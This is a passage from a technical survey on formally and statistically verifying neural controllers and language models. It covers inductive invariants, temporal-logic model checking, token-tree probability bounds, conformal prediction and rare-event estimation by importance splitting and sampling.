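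The monitor for this rule counts down the forbidden steps from 6 to 0. "The monitor is not in error" is not an inductive invariant by itself. It allows a counter of 4 together with h = 0.1, and from there the controller might give a dose and cause an error. That pairing never occurs in a real run, but a check of single steps can't take this into account unless the set excludes it. The following set does:

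| Counter before the step | Smallest h in the set |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.328 |
| 0 | any value |

The pump starts inside the set because its counter is 0. From there, a step without a dose leaves the counter at 0, and a step with a dose moves it to 6 and sets h to 1, as the table requires. If the counter is between 1 and 6, h is at least 0.328, which is too high for a dose. The counter then falls by one and h shrinks by a fifth, which turns each minimum in the table into the next. No step leaves the set, so the controller obeys the rule forever, for any patient and any sensor readings.

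If h shrank by a quarter at each step instead, it could fall to 0.237 with one forbidden step left, and the controller could give a dose one step too early. A sampling test would reveal this only if the sensor readings happened to indicate a dose at exactly that step.

Finding the set is the hard part. A person can do it by hand in a few minutes for a controller with one hidden number, but real networks have far more hidden numbers, and a set that is slightly too large or too small proves nothing.

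### Searching for invariants automatically

Early work on recurrent networks avoided this search. Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the network, making one copy for each step and feeding each copy's hidden vector into the next. The result has no memory, so existing tools for ordinary feed-forward networks can check it. But unrolling 100 steps makes the network about 100 times as large, and the time these tools need can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

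In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) keep the network at its original size by adding the step number t as an extra input and letting each stored value be anything within limits that depend on t. In their example, the network stores one number m, which starts at 0. At each step it reads an input x between −3 and 3, and max(0, m + x) becomes both its output and the new m. The question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps.

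The bound m ≤ 3(t − 1) holds before every step t, by induction. It holds at t = 1, where m is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value of m is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for the next step. Before step 5, m is therefore at most 12, so the output is at most 15 and the answer is no. Because the bound grows with t, it doesn't help when time is unlimited. The output can reach 18 at step 6.

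Their program looks for bounds of this form, which are linear in t. It loosens a bound that fails the one-step check and tightens one that passes but is too weak to prove the property. On one small network, it took 2.5 seconds to settle a question about 180 steps, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues hadn't finished after 24 hours.

The main experiment used six networks of about 220 neurons each that identify speakers by their voices. Jacoby and colleagues checked whether changing each input value by at most 0.01 could make a network prefer its second choice of speaker. They tested 2,850 cases, with sequences of 2 to 20 steps, and proved that this was impossible in 1,919 of them. In the other 931, either the network was vulnerable or the bounds were too loose to rule it out. The program proved less for longer sequences because the straight lines that bound the neurons' values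 keep spreading apart, while the values themselves hardly grow. The sequences were also easier than speech, since each one repeated a single input vector apart from the small changes.

### Temporal logic for agents with memory

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues extended exact checking to all of LTL and to several agents acting in the same environment. Their method applies to networks and environments that piecewise-linear functions can describe or approximate. The environment is defined by a list of what can happen at each step, without probabilities, so a proof covers every listed possibility, and a single possible violation refutes the property, however unlikely it is.

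They show that the problem is decidable for a fixed horizon, meaning that some program always finds the right answer given enough time. Without a fixed horizon it is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every system and formula. Unlike the limits of sampling, this obstacle remains even if the tester knows every weight of the network and every rule of the environment.

Individual cases may still be solvable. Hosseini and colleagues use three methods, each of which can settle some questions and may return "unknown" on others:

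| Method | "Always p" | "Eventually p" |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all trajectories for k steps | can refute | can prove |
| Search for a lasso | no use | can refute |
| Search for an inductive invariant | can prove | can refute |

A lasso refutes "eventually p" if p never holds on it, because the system could repeat the loop forever. A random run of a neural network practically never returns to exactly the same state, but a constraint solver can search for environment choices that bring it back. However, the published procedure can report false lassos, because it only checks whether the sets of states reachable at two different times overlap. Suppose a number starts anywhere between 0 and 1 and grows by 0.5 at each step. The reachable sets at the start and after one step overlap, yet no run ever repeats a value. The search is sound only if it requires both visits to a state to be on the same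 run. The team's program may do this, since its exact encoding has separate variables for each step.

The program can look for an invariant in two ways. It can start with the initial states and keep adding whatever is reachable in one more step, until a step adds nothing new. Or it can start with every conceivable state and calculate where the system could be after one step, two steps and so on, until all the remaining states are safe. It then only has to check the first few steps separately.

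Both searches depend on calculating sets of reachable states, and a small network in the longer version of the paper illustrates a common difficulty. The inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, and the network remembers a number z, which starts at 0. At each step the network computes

u = max(0, b − a), v = max(0, a + b), new z = max(0, u − v + z).

Bound propagation is a fast method that tracks only the smallest and largest possible values of each quantity. It gives u ≤ 1 and v ≥ 0, so z can grow by at most 1 per step. This proves z ≤ 2 after two steps but not after three. In fact, u never exceeds v, because both depend on the same a and b, so z always stays at 0. An exact encoding as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, captures this dependence. The exact encoding is much slower, so Hosseini and colleagues first use the fast bounds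 to simplify the problem.

For the unbounded case, they trained recurrent networks to balance a pole on a moving cart. The property was that the pole never tilts beyond a given angle and the cart never moves more than one unit from the centre. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, the program proved the property for all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a network with a single layer of 16 units, it refuted the property for all four limits, in under three seconds each. With one layer of 32 units, it proved the strictest limit in 41 seconds but timed out after 10,000 seconds on two of the looser ones. A proof for the strictest limit also covers the looser ones, so the time-outs came from the search, not from a fault in the network. All these results are for a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics, and they apply to a real cart only if the approximation's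 error is accounted for.

The effect of length is clearest in a simulated moon landing, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The program checked whether the lander's tilt was below 6 degrees after a given number of steps:

| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Exact encoding (2023) | Exact encoding with fast bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
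| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Each figure is for the tilt at one step. Checking every step up to the tenth with the newest method takes 18 minutes. At ten steps, the gain over the 2023 method is closer to a factor of four, though Hosseini and colleagues describe it as about an order of magnitude for longer horizons. The newest method's time grew eightfold between five and ten steps. If that rate continued, a check at step 20 would take about seven hours and one at step 100 would take longer than the age of the universe, whereas simulating 100 steps takes a fraction of a second.

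Tools that follow sets of states through a network and its environment have a similar limit. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified neural system for drug delivery, notes that these tools' approximation errors compound from step to step, which confines them to finite horizons. It also describes VerSAILLE, an approach that avoids this problem by splitting the proof in two. Engineers first prove, without considering the neural network, that the system stays safe forever if every action is within limits that depend on the current state. They then check that the network's actions are always within those limits. This check concerns one evaluation of the network at a time, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on the length of a trajectory. The approach has worked on aircraft collision-avoidance benchmarks. It requires people to understand the environment well enough to derive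 the limits, which is realistic for aircraft and perhaps for drug levels, but hard to imagine for a conversation.

### Calculating probabilities from a tree of tokens

A language model that draws its tokens at random gives almost any output some positive probability, so it is often more useful to find how likely a violation is than to seek a yes-or-no proof. In *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, Liang, Liu and colleagues do this for recurrent networks by combining calculations on sets of inputs with random sampling. In a language model, the token probabilities are available at every step, and a program can add them up without sampling.

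The full tree of possible outputs is too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^23 outputs of length five. But a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each step, so *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* follows only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen share of the probability and a maximum number of branches. Everything else goes to a terminal state.

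Even so, the trees can be large. For the prompt "The player won because", the paper's program kept the most likely tokens at each step until they covered 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15. Extending the prompt by five tokens with Mistral-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, gave a tree of about 255,000 states that took over 13 hours to build and check. The tree for Gemma-7B, a model of similar size, had only 94 states because its predictions were far more concentrated.

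For Mistral, the paper found a 3.7% probability that the text leans towards male terms. This figure is exact for the paths in the tree, but if each step keeps just 80% of the probability, only 33% is left after five tokens, so the true figure could be much higher. The paper also checked an "always" property, that a story stays above a given readability score for ten tokens, and found a probability of 1.6% for the smaller model Gemma-2B. With a limit of 60% per step, as little as 0.6% of the probability may remain in the tree after ten tokens, so this figure may be low mainly because of the limit.

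In September 2026 the same three researchers turned the missing probability into part of the answer. For each input, the program of Spieker and colleagues works as follows:

1. Ask the model for the probabilities of the next token.
2. Give every token with a probability of at least 0.5% its own branch, and divert the rest to a sink, a state with no way out.
3. Also divert any path whose total probability falls below 0.01%.
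4. Send paths that break the output format to a second sink, and paths that reach 20 tokens without finishing to a third.
5. Once the tree is complete, add up the probabilities of the finished sequences that have the property.

The sum can be computed exactly because the tree has no loops. It is a lower bound on the true probability because every path in the tree is also a path of the model, with the same probability. The upper bound adds the probability of all the diverted paths, as if they would have had the property, except those that broke the output format, which no continuation can repair.

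Suppose that, for one part, finished plans in the right order have 90% of the probability and finished plans in the wrong order have 1%. The program didn't follow the remaining paths to the end: it dropped 8% because their branches had low probability, and 1% reached the length limit. The model therefore writes a correctly ordered plan with a probability between 90% and 99%, and a wrongly ordered one with a probability between 1% and 10%. These bounds have no δ because they don't depend on random samples. Each interval is 9 percentage points wide because the unfinished paths hold 9% of the probability.

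### Perfect accuracy and uncertified probability

Spieker and colleagues applied this to the small transformer that generates manufacturing plans. Its vocabulary has 53 tokens, and there are only 7,840 possible parts. They tested eight versions, trained on 1% to 70% of the data. In the table, a part counts as certified if the lower bound on the probability of a correctly ordered plan (shape-giving, then refining, then finishing) is at least 90%.

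| Share of data used for training | Complete plans correct | Average probability in the low-probability sink | Parts certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 86.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 37.1% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 9.3% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 5.1% | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 2.6% | 100% |

The version trained on 15% of the data got every test plan right, yet 9.3% of its probability went to branches that the program didn't follow. Both are possible because the accuracy test always took the most probable token. A factory that did the same would never see the other branches. It wouldn't need the tree either, because running the model once on each of the 7,840 parts would show whether every plan obeys the ordering rule. That 9.3% matters only if the factory draws tokens at random, for instance to get several plans for the same part.

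In the model trained on 10% of the data and every later version, no path in the tree broke the rule. A part went uncertified only when more than a tenth of its probability fell outside the tree. The rise from 25.2% for the 10% model to 97.1% therefore means that the model became more certain of its plans. It is not evidence that the 10% model often got the order wrong, or that later versions learned to avoid wrongly ordered plans.

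The absence of violations in the tree also doesn't prove that the model never makes them. Spieker and colleagues point out that their lower bound is conservative for good outcomes but not for bad ones. For the version trained on 70% of the data, violations could have any probability from zero to about 2.6% on average. Ordinary sampling can give a tighter bound, since 299 plans without a violation for the same part would bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence. But building the tree takes only about as much computation as sampling one plan, because the tree has about 18 states at this level of training.

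A tester could combine the methods by building the tree, confirming that it contains no violation, and then sampling only from the diverted branches in proportion to their probability. If 2.6% of the probability was diverted and 299 plans sampled from those branches contain no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation is at most 1% of 2.6%, or 0.026%. Sampling whole plans from the start would take about 11,500 plans without a violation to reach the same bound.

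Building a larger tree had limited benefit. When Spieker and colleagues lowered the threshold for the best-trained version from 0.5% to 0.01%, the diverted share fell only from 2.5% to 1.9%, because the model spreads the remaining probability over many very unlikely tokens. They also reopened the most probable diverted branches. After five rounds, the median diverted share had fallen from 9.0% to 6.7% for the version trained on 15% of the data, but only from 92.9% to 91.9% for the one trained on 1%.

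The tree is better at finding violations that have a noticeable probability. For the version trained on 1% of the data, a shortest-path algorithm found the wrongly ordered plan with the highest probability, 0.35%. This plan starts with a grinding operation that belongs at the end. A tester would need to sample about 850 plans for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### A larger vocabulary

The same program also handled an 87-million-parameter model that writes molecules as strings of characters, using a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts of one or two atoms each and used a standard chemistry program to judge whether each finished molecule was chemically possible.

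The trees had 13,150 states on average, compared with 16 to 18 for the well-trained planning models. Building one took 485 seconds on average and checking it took another 43, so all 200 prompts needed about 29 hours of computing. For 110 prompts, the tree contained no valid molecule. For the other 90, finished strings accounted for 24.8% of the probability on average and valid molecules for 8.4%, so about two thirds of the finished strings, weighted by probability, were chemically impossible.

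That share covers only the strings that finished inside the tree. About 75% of the probability went to the sinks, and those strings, with at most 20 tokens and fairly likely continuations, may not be typical of what the model writes. The true probability of a valid molecule could be several times higher than 8.4%. The 110 prompts without a valid molecule may well lead to valid ones on branches that the program didn't follow.

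### Certified probability shrinks with length

Spieker and colleagues have not yet tried sequences much longer than 20 tokens, and arithmetic suggests that doing so will be difficult. If each step diverts a fraction d of the remaining probability, then (1 − d)^H is left after H steps. The probability of a run without failures has the same formula, with the step failure rate in place of d.

| Steps | Still in the tree if each step diverts 0.5% | Largest loss per step that leaves 90% in the tree |
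|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 0.53% |
| 200 | 37% | 0.053% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 0.011% |

After 1,000 steps, the interval for almost any property would run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, even if the model never breaks the rule. A sampling test doesn't have this problem because it needs the same number of clean runs at any length. Sampling only the diverted branches no longer helps, because at this length they contain nearly everything the model could write.

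Following more branches reduces the loss but makes the tree larger. With two branches at every step, there are about a million paths after 20 steps and 10^60 after 200. Dropping paths below 0.01% limits this growth, since at most 10,000 separate paths can each have that much probability, but it also excludes most long texts. If a model gives each token it writes a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole text falls below 0.01% after 42 tokens. Any particular paragraph from a language model is usually much less likely than that, so the program would divert practically all of them.

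Early violations are an exception. A temporal safety property is violated as soon as a bad prefix is complete, so a program could stop there and count the prefix's whole probability as a failure. A tree 20 tokens deep can therefore give a valid lower bound on the failure rate of a much longer output, although it can't show that the rest is safe.

Developers can also reduce the loss by changing how the model chooses its tokens. If the deployed system discards exactly the tokens that the tree leaves out and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 100%, the threshold causes no loss. The only remaining losses come from the length limit and from dropping improbable paths. For short outputs such as manufacturing plans, a developer could remove those limits too and calculate the deployed system's exact failure rate.

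## Simulation of controllers and methods for rare failures

For a large controller in a complicated environment, proof and exact calculation often take too long or require a simplified model of the physics. Testers can still simulate the controller many times and count the failures, which works well when a few percent of runs fail. If only one run in a million fails, plain simulation almost never produces a failure. Testers then use methods that make failures more common in the simulation and correct the estimated failure rate to account for the change.

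### Three controllers and their run counts

Zarei, Wang and Pajic (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested neural controllers for three simulated machines:

- A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill within a time limit.
- A two-legged robot has to walk a given distance within five seconds without falling, drifting sideways or tilting by more than 45 degrees.
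- An electromagnet has to hold a magnet at a height that changes at random, and the accumulated error over five seconds has to stay below a limit.

The robot's network has layers of 400 neurons, which made it too large for the exact tools of the time. The electromagnet's network also receives some earlier inputs and outputs, so it has a short memory.

Each test asks whether the probability of meeting the requirement is above or below a threshold. The program simulates a batch of runs from random starting conditions and uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to calculate an error probability for the current answer. If this is above the chosen level, it simulates another batch. These are averages over 100 repetitions, for a level of 1%:

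| Requirement | Threshold | True probability | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the top within 10 seconds | 30% | above | 7 | under 0.01 s |
| | 60% | above | 24 | 0.03 s |
| | 90% | below | 160 | 0.2 s |
| Robot walks a distance of 3 safely | 80% | above | 160 | 0.55 s |
| | 88% | below | 140 | 0.43 s |
| | 98% | below | 11 | 0.02 s |
| Magnet's error stays below 1.1 | 50% | above | 330 | 55 s |
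| | 70% | below | 56 | 9.6 s |
| | 90% | below | 9 | 1.5 s |

(The published tables need some care. For the car and the magnet, "true" means that the probability is below the threshold. The robot's thresholds appear as tolerated failure rates of 2%, 12% and 20%. Otherwise the robot would be more likely to complete a long walk than a short one.)

Within each group, the requirement and run length stay the same, but the number of runs varies by a factor of about 15 to 37 because the distance between the true probability p and the threshold varies. At a distance d, a test with a 1% error probability needs roughly 5.4 × p(1 − p) / d² runs, so halving the distance quadruples the number of runs. If the true probability for the magnet were 55%, this formula would give about 540, 60 and 11 runs for the three thresholds, not far from the actual 330, 56 and 9.

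The formula being checked has little effect on the number of runs needed. The magnet needed the most runs, although its requirement is the easiest to check. Its accumulated error can only grow, so Zarei and colleagues looked only at the final value. The robot's requirement combines one "eventually" with three "always" conditions, yet it never took more than 160 runs. Run length doesn't explain the counts either, since the robot and the magnet both run for five simulated seconds. Run length affects the time per run, but the simulator matters far more here, as a magnet run took about 50 times as long as a robot run.

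The counts are low partly because the questions are easy. Zuliani and colleagues note that when a probability is far from a threshold, comparing the two takes fewer runs than estimating the probability. None of the thresholds here is above 98%, whereas showing that a machine fails in at most 1% of runs would take 299 runs without a failure.

The test is also less reliable than its stated error level. It recalculates a Clopper–Pearson result after every batch and stops when the result looks good enough, a practice Budde and colleagues warn against. If the true probability is just above the threshold, the test is almost as likely to reach the wrong conclusion as the right one. In one magnet test with an intended error probability of 5%, 8 of the 100 repetitions disagreed with the majority. Eight or more errors would occur about 13% of the time even if the true error rate were 5%, so this is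 only weak evidence of the problem.

### A neural driver on a racetrack

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) combines a trained network with a Markov decision process, which is like a Markov chain except that an action must be chosen at each step. Using the network to choose every action turns the process into an ordinary Markov chain, from which a tester can sample runs.

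The test case is a car on a grid. At each step, the car can change its speed by at most one unit in each direction, but the road is slippery and 20% of these changes have no effect. The network's inputs are the car's position, speed, and distances to the walls and the goal. The network has no memory, but a car that is going too fast may crash several steps later.

For every cell of the map, the team estimated the probability of "eventually a crash" and of "no crash until the goal". The estimates were accurate to one percentage point with 95% confidence, and runs stopped after at most 10,000 steps. On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 10%. On the other two it was above 50% over large parts of the track.

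This analysis found faults that did not show up in the training score. On one map, the score rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, but the probability of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%. In another test, the road was more slippery, so half of the speed changes failed. There, the network matched the best possible driver, which could be calculated exactly for this map, only near the goal.

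To see how the amount of computation grows, the team divided the same track into finer grids, with up to almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly changed, as the theory for independent draws predicts, but the time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map because each run took longer.

The number of runs needed depended more on how well the network drove. Networks with little training crashed early and well-trained ones usually reached the goal, so both were quick to check. Networks in between were the slowest to check, because success rates near one half take the most runs to estimate.

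### How close a run came to failing

A pass tells the tester nothing about how narrow it was. Signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for numerical signals, comes with a number for this, called robustness. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. One calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- A comparison such as "dose below 10 mg" gives the margin, so a dose of 9.5 mg scores 0.5.
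- "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

A pump that gives doses of 6, 9.5 and 7 mg therefore has a robustness of 0.5 for "always below 10 mg". If 299 clean runs all have margins of at least 3 mg, the tester has some reason to expect a lower failure rate than if many margins are near zero. But the zero-failure bound is the same in both cases because it uses only passes and failures. Using the margins to get a tighter bound requires an assumption about how they are distributed.

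The robustness score depends on how the tester writes the rule. For the spacing rule, one could use the number of steps between two doses, minus six. Doses at steps 3 and 7 then score −2. This score doesn't measure how close the network came to ordering a dose at step 5, because it uses only the doses the pump gave. Combining conditions can also mix units. If a robot must keep its head above a certain height and its tilt below a certain angle, robustness is the smaller of a length and an angle, so switching from metres to centimetres can change which one is smaller.

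### One score for a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next error. Suppose a network predicts the drug level in a patient's blood over the next 100 steps. The tester wants a band around the prediction that contains the patient's entire curve with 95% probability. The tester has a calibration set of k earlier trajectories for which both the prediction and the true curve are known.

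One method calculates a separate bound for each step. To keep the total failure probability within 5% over 100 steps, the union bound allows each step's bound to fail with probability at most 5% / 100 = 0.05%. The tester sorts the k errors at each step and uses one of the largest as the bound. The new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the k + 1 errors, so it is the largest with probability 1/(k + 1). For this to be at most 0.05%, k must be at least 1,999.

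The other method gives each trajectory a single score, its largest error at any step. The same argument applies, but now the tester can allow the full 5%, so k only has to be 19.

| | Separate bound at each step | One score per trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed error for 100 steps | 0.05% per step | 5% per trajectory |
| Smallest calibration set for 100 steps | 1,999 | 19 |
| Smallest calibration set for 1,000 steps | 19,999 | 19 |

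The 95% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 trajectories, the bound is the largest score among them, and it has a 38% chance of covering less than 95% of future patients. To be 95% confident of covering at least 95% of them, the tester needs 59 trajectories, the same number as in the zero-failure bound with ε and δ both at 5%.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) gives two methods for predicting whether a run in progress will break a rule. In both, a recurrent network predicts the rest of the trajectory. The direct method calculates the robustness of the predicted trajectory and uses conformal prediction to bound how far this can exceed the true robustness. It reports the run as safe if the predicted robustness is larger than this bound. The indirect method puts a separate bound around each predicted state, then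 finds the worst robustness that these bounds allow.

They tested both methods on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 steps. For a 95% guarantee, the indirect method needs at least 3,999 calibration trajectories, and the team had 5,680. Every test run that either method reported as safe was safe. The indirect method gave more pessimistic robustness values, but it can show which part of a rule is at risk. For a simulated car in a long bend, the team had only 200 calibration trajectories because the simulator runs in real time. These were enough for separate bounds on at most ten steps, so they used only the direct method. In 200 test runs with two controllers, one run that the method reported as safe then left the permitted part of the lane.

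The guarantee means that at most 5% of *all* runs are reported as safe and then break the rule. If the program reports only one run in ten as safe, up to half of those could break it.

Errors usually grow over time, so when a single score records the largest error, the last few steps determine it and the band is needlessly wide at the start. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore multiplies each step's error by a weight before taking the largest. It fits the weights on a separate set of trajectories to make the bound as tight as possible, because fitting them on the calibration set would invalidate the guarantee.

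With a target of 95%, their regions for predicting where pedestrians would walk over the next 20 steps contained the whole path in 95.6% of cases, while separate bounds at each step contained it in 99.45%. The higher coverage came from regions that were much larger than necessary, which would leave a robot that has to avoid them less room to move. For the F-16's altitude over 25 steps, the figures were 95.3% and 99.3%.

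Later work extends the idea. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) uses one normalised score for all the predictions a planner makes during a run, including updated ones. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) applies both the step-by-step bound and the single score to estimates of a system's current state. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) also covers the time between measurements, provided the tester knows how fast the measured quantity can change.

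### A changed controller

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration trajectories and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent runs of the same system under the same conditions are exchangeable, but the steps within a single run generally aren't, so each trajectory has to count as one data point.

Changing the policy breaks exchangeability, because the new trajectories come from a different distribution. Even a small change can weaken the guarantee over a long horizon. Suppose an update makes the pump controller choose a different action with probability 0.1% at each step. Over 100 steps, up to 9.5% of runs could differ from what the old controller would have done, so the guarantee drops from 95% to 85.5%. Exchangeability also fails if the system acts on the predictions, for example by braking whenever the program predicts a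 violation, unless the calibration runs included this braking.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) handles such changes by widening the bound, which requires a limit on how far the distribution can have shifted. If a change affects at most 4% of trajectories, a 99% bound from the old data still guarantees 95% coverage for the new system. Computing that 99% bound takes at least 99 calibration trajectories. If the change could affect 5% or more, no finite bound from the old data guarantees 95% coverage without further assumptions. Calibrating on new runs of the updated controller avoids this problem.

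### Importance splitting

Suppose the pump gives an overdose in one run out of a million, so q = 10⁻⁶. A sample of n runs contains nq failures on average, and the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√(nq). Reducing this error to 10% takes 100 failures, or about 10⁸ runs.

Importance splitting breaks the rare event into several more common ones. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses a version of it, traces the idea back to Kahn and Harris in 1951. For the pump, it could work like this:

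1. Choose a score that measures progress towards failure, such as the highest drug level so far, and divide it into six levels, the last of which is an overdose.
2. Start 5,400 runs from the beginning. Stop each when it reaches the first level or the horizon ends, and save the full state of those that reach the level. Suppose 540 do, a fraction of 0.1.
3. Draw 5,400 starting points at random from the saved states, allowing repeats. Continue from each with new random numbers until the run reaches the second level or the horizon ends.
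4. Repeat this for the remaining levels.
5. Multiply the six fractions. If each is 0.1, the result is 10⁻⁶.

The multiplication is valid because a run can reach a level only by passing all the lower ones, even if it jumps over several in one step. The probability of an overdose is therefore the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second given that the run reached the first, and so on.

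In the ideal case, the squared relative error of each fraction is (1 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 5,400) = 0.00167. Six of these add up to 0.01, which gives a relative standard error of 10%. The whole test takes 6 × 5,400 = 32,400 run segments, about 3,000 times fewer than the 10⁸ full runs that plain sampling needs.

This ideal requires that every state saved at a level has the same chance of reaching the next. In practice, some are much more dangerous than others. After a few levels, most of the surviving runs may descend from a handful of original ones, perhaps all with the same unusual patient. The 5,400 segments at each level are then far from independent, and the true error is larger than 10%. Repeating the whole procedure several times gives a more reliable estimate of the error.

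Adaptive versions set each level from the current scores, for example at the score that the top tenth of the runs reach, so testers don't have to fix the levels in advance.

### What splitting requires of a learned model

A tester must be able to save and restore the full state. For a recurrent controller, this includes the hidden vector, the states of the environment and the monitor, and the number of steps left. This is easier for a language model that only writes text, because the token prefix is the whole state. For an agent that acts on other systems, the tester needs a simulated environment that can be copied, since nobody can return a real patient to an earlier state or unsend an email.

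The continuation must also be random. If the controller and its environment are both deterministic, every copy of a saved state produces the same run. The tester then has to vary something else, such as the initial conditions or the input.

Finally, the method needs a usable score. When a violation requires several events in order, such as a sensor dropout, an alarm and then an override, the monitor can supply the levels by counting how many have occurred. This count is less helpful for the spacing rule, because a single wrong dose during the lock-out violates it. The tester could instead use how strongly the network favours giving a dose, if that number is available.

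Splitting can give badly wrong estimates when the score misses a route to failure. Suppose the pump can cause an overdose in two ways. The drug can build up gradually, with a probability of 10⁻⁶, or a sensor fault at a low drug level can trigger one enormous dose, with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The drug level does not predict the second route. The first 5,400 runs include such a fault in only about 5% of tests. The other 95% give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, which is eleven times too low. This figure would look reliable because the repetitions would differ little. The tests that do include a fault give about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is far too high, so the estimates are right only when averaged over many tests.

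### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the probabilities of events in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a sensor drops out in 0.1% of real runs. The tester makes it drop out in 50% of simulated runs and gives each run with a dropout a weight of 0.1% / 50% = 0.002. If 20 out of 1,000 runs fail, all of them after a dropout, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.004%. The tester needs to know both the real and the changed probabilities. The tester doesn't have to restart runs from saved states, but still needs some idea of what leads to failure to choose a good change. If the sensor never drops out in the failures that matter most, this simulation makes them harder to find.

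The weights can also become more uneven as texts get longer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that for a language model the weight of a whole text is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences can multiply into weights that vary enormously. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 100 tokens, the effective sample size is about 37% of the number of texts sampled. After 1,000 tokens, it is 0.0045%, so a million texts carry about as much information as 45 equally weighted ones.

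### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates how often random input makes a small transformer rank a given token highest at a single step, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The model is deterministic once it has its input, so restarting it would only repeat the same result. The paper therefore applies splitting to the model's internal activations and randomly perturbs the copies after each level to make them differ.

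Earlier methods that searched for suitable inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method largely avoids this, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution, and its estimates are biased where that distribution differs from the activations of real inputs. Another method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Parulekar and Liu suggest that this method may suit a cautious safety audit better, because underestimating a catastrophic risk is worse than a false alarm.

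In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) search for extremely hard-to-read stories among whole 100-token continuations from a small model that writes children's stories. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result in a way that favours text that is harder to read. It repeats this with several strengths of bias, then combines the samples and corrects for the bias.

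Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million ordinary stories contain, the method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. Many of the least readable stories repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave some of these stories a high probability. Doubling the number of steps still changed some of the most extreme estimates substantially, so Dorman and colleagues trust them only to the right order of magnitude. They also warn that a property that is zero for almost every text cannot guide the search. The search needs a score that rises smoothly as a text gets closer to having the property.

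*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting on unfinished texts. At regular intervals, the program sorts the texts into groups and gives each group about the same number of copies, however rare the group is. Each copy carries a weight, and the total weight of each group stays the same, so the final estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped.

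They tested this on toxic stories from a model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, a little over a million ordinary samples gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to just 13 toxic stories. They then ran the new method 40 times with 14,336 stories each:

| Grouping of unfinished stories | Estimates of exactly zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.2% | 0.18 |
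| Toxicity so far | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| The model's internal activations at first, toxicity later | 2.9% | 2.16 |

Plain sampling of 14,336 stories would give an estimate of zero about 84% of the time. Grouping by toxicity seldom gave zero, but its estimates varied so much that plain sampling would have been more than twice as efficient. The toxicity of a story's opening poorly predicts how the story ends. The activations contain more information about what comes later, and using them early on made the method about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

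That gain is modest, since splitting with ideal levels would be about 400 times as efficient at this probability. The best grouping's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the probability itself, so a single repetition gives only a rough estimate. The comparison value is also uncertain because it is based on 13 events, which gives a relative standard error of about 28%.

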